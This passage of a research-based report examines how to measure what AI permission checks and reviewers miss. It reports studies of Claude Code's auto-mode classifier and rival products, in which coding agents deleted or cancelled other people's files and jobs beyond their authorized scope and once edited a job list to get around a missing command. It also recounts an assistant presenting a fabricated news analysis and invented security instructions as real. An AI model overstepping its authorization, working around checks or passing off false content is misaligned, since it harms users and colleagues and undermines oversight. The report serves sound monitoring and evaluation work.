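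People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the approval fatigue described earlier, although even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

The study probably underestimates how well people do on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands also suited the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous and it did not have to interpret vague requests. The published results don't report false alarms, which matter because a check that refused every command would have stopped all 1,053.

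Anthropic sells the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. But even if developers working on their own code stopped three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still stop less than half as many as the classifier.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

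Users choose which mode to work in, though. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, and would look worse even if manual review were just as good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

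Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference is that rejecting a plan is a normal way to improve it, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user found a mistake. But plans are also easier to judge. A plan arrives once and describes the work in terms of the goal, whereas the fortieth command of a session may make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier ones. If an agent's plan listed the branches it meant to delete, users could make that important decision while they were still paying attention.

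### A test built on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how vague they are, how many targets they could cover, and whether the targets are in a test area or a shared one. An answer key lists what the agent may change. The forbidden targets are similar to the permitted ones, such as another person's job with the same ticket number.

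Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks and took 253 actions that changed something. A stronger Claude model labeled each action by comparing it with the answer key. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| File edits, which pass by rule | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
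| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Part of the 81% comes from edits to files in the project folder, which made up more than a third of the actions and which the classifier never examined. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead. Anthropic lets edits pass on the grounds that users can undo them, which is true of source code but less so of a file that controls a running system. The missing commands were a feature of the test, so edits may cause a smaller share of the misses in ordinary projects, though teams that manage servers through configuration files have more reason to worry.

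The classifier also did badly on the actions it judged. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on this test a block was no evidence that the action was unsafe. It was stricter in shared areas, where the miss rate across all actions fell from 88% to 75% but the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, turning auto mode on raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

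Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed their cases at the edge of what the user had authorized. Agents do cross that edge when requests are vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 2,208 variants of operations requests to five combinations of agent and model with confirmation turned off. In the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the combination. Vague descriptions of the target were the most harmful, and the agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious.

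### Three products and a sentence about scope

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on OpenAI's Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). All three have a model that approves actions in the user's place.

| | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes |
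|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 |

Each check judged the actions of its own agent, so the miss rates don't rank the three checks fairly. The last column depends on the agent as well as the check. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84, so Claude Code would have done less damage even with an equally weak check. There was no statistically significant evidence that any of the three checks could distinguish permitted actions from the others.

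The verdicts were also unstable. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier, it allowed 10 of them in one run and 16 in another.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. When the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, the check has no stated rule that would forbid it.

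So the researchers added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the test area that belong to Alex and to the login component. They submitted the same recorded actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
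| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms fell together. A stricter threshold would have reduced one and raised the other, so the improvement came from better information.

Using a stronger model as the check did not have this effect. With the original requests, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

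The results of earlier commands reduced misses only when the limits were clear. Across ten model settings in a common test procedure, adding those results to the original requests left the miss rate about the same, at 62% with them and 58% without. When the scope was stated, adding the results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was greatest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. This suggests that Anthropic's decision to hide results from the classifier raises the miss rate for users who state their limits carefully.

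Other misses remained because Codex's check rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is, and the two ratings can conflict. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. A better model wouldn't necessarily correct this, since the product's developers have to decide which rating takes priority.

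The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action that the answer key labelled out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These are best-case results, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the limits and write them down correctly, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken limits. Developers can also train an agent to use no more authority than its task needs. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with a small model, and the share of test runs in which it used excess authority fell from 4.6%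 to 0.8%. They designed the test tasks themselves, and they see such training as an addition to permission checks.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

The tests of Claude Code's classifier present very different problems:

| Test | What the classifier had to recognise | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | A clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | A real overeager action that someone had noticed | 17% |
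| Ji and colleagues, April | A target just outside the permitted set | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same, with newer models | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same, with the limits in the request | 8% |

(The 70% leaves out file edits, as the November figures do.)

OpenAI's results show the same contrast. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's check caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behavior, such as irreversible operations and weakened security. A later version caught 7% on AmPermBench.

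Results this far apart can all be correct, because the overall miss rate depends strongly on the mix of cases. If the classifier misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 54% of ambiguous ones, and one action in seven is ambiguous, it misses about 17% overall. This is only an illustration, since the versions differ. The miss rate is likely to be nearer the low figures for a developer who gives precise instructions about their own code, and nearer the high ones for someone who asks an agent to tidy up a cluster that several teams share.

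AmPermBench's answer key sometimes enforces limits that the prompt doesn't state. Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt, but it protects other people's jobs even when the prompt refers to "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". This isn't enough reason to dismiss the benchmark as unfair, because it consists largely of cases like the ones Anthropic itself says auto mode should block. Anthropic's examples include an agent that deletes remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches", and one that is told to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name.

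Blocking every ambiguous action would also stop a lot of permitted work, and the false-alarm rates on these tasks are already high. Often the best response is for the agent to ask whose jobs the user means. Auto mode works against this to some extent by encouraging Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions.

Users can supply the missing limits. The classifier reads the project's file of standing instructions, so a team can write down once which systems and whose files an agent may touch. It also applies limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. For a limit that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action outright. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use such rules for commands that delete whole folders.

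Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own study gives little reason to trust the review of someone who has clicked through 50 prompts. A person who sees only the few commands that affect a live system, and who knows which database they meant, is much better placed to catch mistakes, though none of these studies measured how many such a reviewer would catch.

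## Measuring what slips through

A team that reviews only flagged outputs can measure a check's precision but not its miss rate. In the opening example, reviewers find that 160 of the 650 flags are real mistakes. They would find the same 160 whether the check had missed 40 errors or 400, because nobody reviewed the outputs containing the missed errors.

A check can therefore have high precision and still miss most mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although model judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects.

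User reports reveal only some misses, so they give an upper limit on the catch rate. Guan and Zhou (2026) calculate this limit for basketball referees in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*. After close games, the NBA reviews every call from the last two minutes but lists only the non-calls that its reviewers consider important. In 223 games, referees correctly called 591 fouls, and the league listed 170 that they had missed. The referees' catch rate was therefore at most 591/(591 + 170), or 78%. If the league listed 60% of the missed fouls, the catch rate was 68%, and if it listed 30%, the catch rate was 51%.

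Similarly, an operator with 160 confirmed flags and ten user-reported misses knows only that the catch rate is at most 94%, while the actual rate in the opening example is 80%.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to measure missed errors is to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among all unflagged outputs is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). If the true rate were 1%, only about 5% of such samples (0.99³⁰⁰) would contain no errors. For error-free samples of other sizes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

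A sample with no errors doesn't rule out a low catch rate. If 1% of the 9,350 unflagged outputs were wrong, about 94 errors would have been missed, and the catch rate would be only 63%. In the example, the error rate among unflagged outputs is 0.43%, and more than a quarter of samples of 300 would contain no errors. This rate is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is the same 40 missed errors as a share of all errors (20%) rather than of all unflagged outputs.

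To estimate the catch rate, let *a* be the number of errors among the flagged outputs, *N* the number of unflagged outputs, *m* the size of the sample and *k* the number of errors in it. Each error in the sample stands for *N*/*m* errors among the unflagged outputs, so

catch rate ≈ *a* / (*a* + *kN*/*m*).

Suppose auditors review 1,000 of the 9,350 unflagged outputs and find four errors. They would estimate that all the unflagged outputs contain 37 errors, which gives a catch rate of 81%. At six minutes per output, the audit takes 100 hours, yet the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate still runs from about 63% to 92%.

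A common mistake is to pool the flagged cases and the sample as if they were the full set. Auditors would then count 164 errors, 160 of them flagged, and report a catch rate of 98%. In simulations from *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), this mistake raised the estimated catch rate by 13 percentage points on average.

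Tang and colleagues also tested the correct method on a program that searches health records for signs that breast cancer has returned. Staff had read all 2,503 patients' charts, so the researchers knew the program caught 63% of recurrences within three years. They repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged charts, and 95% of their estimates of that share fell between 45% and 87%. The estimates varied this much because each sample contained, on average, only about two missed recurrences.

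Auditors can draw more of the sample from outputs that the check scored as fairly risky, as long as they weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. In the simulations, this reduced the typical error by about 4% when the scores predicted misses well, and made little difference otherwise. Outputs scored as low-risk still need some chance of selection, because the model's confident errors end up among them.

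These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, finding four errors means the sample contains about eight, and the estimated catch rate falls from 81% to 68%. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 2%. Auditors therefore need more time and better sources than ordinary reviewers. They also shouldn't know which outputs passed the check, so it helps to mix in some flagged ones.

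### Planting known errors

An operator can plant errors to measure how often auditors or an automated check miss them. If a check flags 45 of 60 planted errors, its catch rate on them is 75%. Planting errors takes far fewer reviews than a random audit when real errors are rare, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system withheld every answer with an error of the four kinds that exact rules cover, such as a table that doesn't exist. For each kind that a model had to judge, such as the wrong time period, it withheld 70% to 90% of the answers.

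However, the system withheld only 44% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. It also withheld 36% of the correct answers, so its score barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The results on planted errors also overstated how well the system caught errors, because it withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before anyone altered them. Running the unaltered versions through the check shows how much of the apparent catch rate comes from answers the system would have withheld anyway.

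In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while the real bugs were part of code that a language model had written to look right.

The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), software looked for errors in scientific data by comparing values from different papers. It caught every planted error in units or scale but only 58% of planted errors overall. An operator who planted only unit errors would have measured a detection rate of 100%.

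Errors that audits, users and staff have already found are better test cases than planted ones because they don't look artificial. But putting them back through the check still leaves out any kind of error that nobody has noticed.

### Comparing two reviews

Two independent reviews of the same outputs can give an estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose the first review finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 15 are in both. The second review found 15 of the first one's 60, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all errors, then its 50 errors imply a total of 200:

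total ≈ (60 × 50) / 15 = 200.

| | Second review found | Second review missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review found | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| First review missed | 35 | 105 (estimated) | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Together the reviews found 95 errors and missed an estimated 105. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to Petersen, who used it to count fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who used it to count waterfowl in 1930. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that software engineers later applied it to defects found by different inspectors. It also gives a version for small numbers, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For these reviews, that version estimates the total number of errors as 61 × 51 / 16 − 1, or about 193.

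The method assumes that an error the first reviewer finds is no easier for the second reviewer to find than any other error. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose there are actually 200 errors and the reviews again find 60 and 50, but 30 of these are found by both. The estimate is now 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 errors. Since the reviews found 80 different errors, the operator would conclude that they missed 20, when they missed 120. This overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 between the reviews, almost the same as the average among the nine model judges in Kohli's panel.

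Running one model twice is even worse. When Mahmud had three models review each design five times, each model's five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Two reviews by the same model would find nearly the same errors, so the estimate would suggest that almost none were left.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that this failure can occur without any sign in the output. The study used the same method to count an AI agent's actions from two incomplete logs that had lost records during the same outages. The estimates were about 54 actions too low on average, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

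The results improved greatly when Theodoro compared the logs with a different kind of evidence, the final state of the files and records that the agent had changed. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after Theodoro excluded 23 for problems with their data. An operator should likewise choose two reviews that fail for different reasons, such as a person reading the answer and a program checking its facts against a database.

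Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If the reviewers describe the same error differently and the operator counts it twice, the overlap between their findings looks too small. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm each error before counting it.

### How little a small test shows

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain answer if it contains few errors. The nine misses among Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The Wilson interval gives this range:

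(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured miss rate, *n* is the number of errors in the test, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 52 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 5 of 52 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 90 of 520 | 17% | 14% to 21% |

If a new version of a check missed five errors where the old one missed nine, the difference could easily be luck. Testing on ten times as many errors would make the uncertainty interval about a third as wide. But if 2% of outputs contain errors, someone would have to label about 26,000 outputs to collect the 520 errors needed.

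A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly on small tests. With no misses in 52 cases, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the check could never miss. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against such formulas on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for tests with pass-or-fail results.

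None of these intervals allow for mistakes in the answer key, which matter most when misses are rare. Mahmud found that the original tests had wrongly marked six of 120 designs as faulty. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Rechecking every miss by hand takes little time and can change the result more than adding cases would.

### How checks decay

A miss rate measured in January may be wrong by June. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems in use. They note that a model can get worse while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use stay normal, and that few researchers have tested monitoring methods over long periods of real use.

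New inputs can make a checker raise more false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether citations are real. Most raised far more false alarms on papers from 2024 and 2025 than on papers from 2021 to 2023, and several flagged at least 59% of the recent genuine papers. Their catch rates also rose, because they flagged most citations, real or fake. An operator who tracked only the catch rate would have thought the checks were improving.

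The model that a check examines also changes. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a fixed checker agreed less and less with outside judges as the image model it scored was trained further. Retraining the checker on its own verdicts helped only briefly, and the best correlation with the judges fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. Because this model was trained to satisfy its checker, agreement may fall less after ordinary updates.

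A language model used as a checker can change when its provider updates it or the operator edits its prompt. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models raised fewer false alarms when their context included an earlier audit and repair. The paper warns that fewer false alarms may only mean that a model has become less likely to flag anything. Human review also changes as reviewers get tired, learn to trust the system or leave.

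Operators can watch four signs, but each has more than one explanation:

| Sign | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More errors, or unfamiliar inputs | Fewer errors, or a check that has weakened or stopped |
| Precision | More errors, or a check that flags only obvious ones | Fewer errors, or a weaker check |
| Override rate | More errors, or stricter reviewers | Fewer errors, or reviewers who have stopped looking |
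| Delay before someone reviews a flag or discovers an error | A backlog, or errors that are harder to notice | Spare capacity, or careless reviewing |

An improving model and a failing check can look almost identical. Here are two ways the opening example could change:

| Per 10,000 outputs | Model improves: base rate falls to 1% | Check weakens: catch rate falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 575 | 570 |
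| Precision | 14% | 14% |
| Mistakes missed | 20 | 120 |

The operator can't tell these two cases apart by looking at the flags, but can by auditing a random sample of unflagged outputs. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two errors in the first case and 13 in the second.

*Who Drifted* (2026) recommends regularly running the checker on a fixed set of human-labeled cases to find out whether the checker itself has changed. Since the cases and labels stay the same, any lasting change in the scores must come from the checker. The fixed set can't show whether the checker can handle new kinds of input, so the operator still needs fresh samples.

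### Silent failures in a running agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a rare long-term record of failures that monitoring missed in a personal assistant, which has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant does about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its setup and behaviour.

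Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the test environment | 1 | A missing command made working tools appear unavailable |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and worked without it for five days |
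| Software hid an error or its cause | 5 | A digest failed twice with a generic message that hid the cause, a used-up quota |
| The system presented false content as real | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

The backups failed because macOS had denied the backup job access to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The system's log of denied requests finally showed the cause.

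People reading the assistant's messages found about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Failures caused by the computer's environment appeared only when the code ran on the real machine. The system's self-checks found some others. Software tests found almost none, partly because Wu counted only failures the tests had missed.

In the most striking incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the resulting error messages where notes for a model to analyse should have been. Asked to find connections between topics, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the owner received it as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models.) The most important fix was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

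In another case, the software stored a system alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and gave made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

Wu puts two other incidents in the same group, but neither began with an error message in a model's context. In one, a model call failed and a simple script filled the weekly review with leftover headings, then recorded that the model had succeeded. In the other, a model read a list of relevant research papers and announced a software release that hadn't taken place.

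A check for fluent writing would probably have passed the invented news analysis, and comparing the analysis with its source notes might not have caught the problem either, because the notes contained the error messages. It is safer for the software to confirm that the notes contain real data before the model sees them.

Because of a mismatch in field names, 67 of the 827 checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time for months. The fault was discovered when someone deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and nothing failed. Planting an error can therefore reveal a check that isn't working, even when the error is too easy to catch to give a realistic catch rate.

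Wu also looked back at the first 15 incidents. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. By Wu's own assessment, for 13 of the 15, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of similar failures. Most of the original misses involved a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for.

The owner now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would. This can reveal new kinds of failure, but it doesn't give a miss rate unless the outputs are a random sample. The 70% figure may be unusually high because the owner was so attentive. The owner and an AI assistant also classified the incidents without outside reviewers. The study covers one system and includes only failures that someone eventually noticed, so undetected failures may have lasted longer than 60 days.
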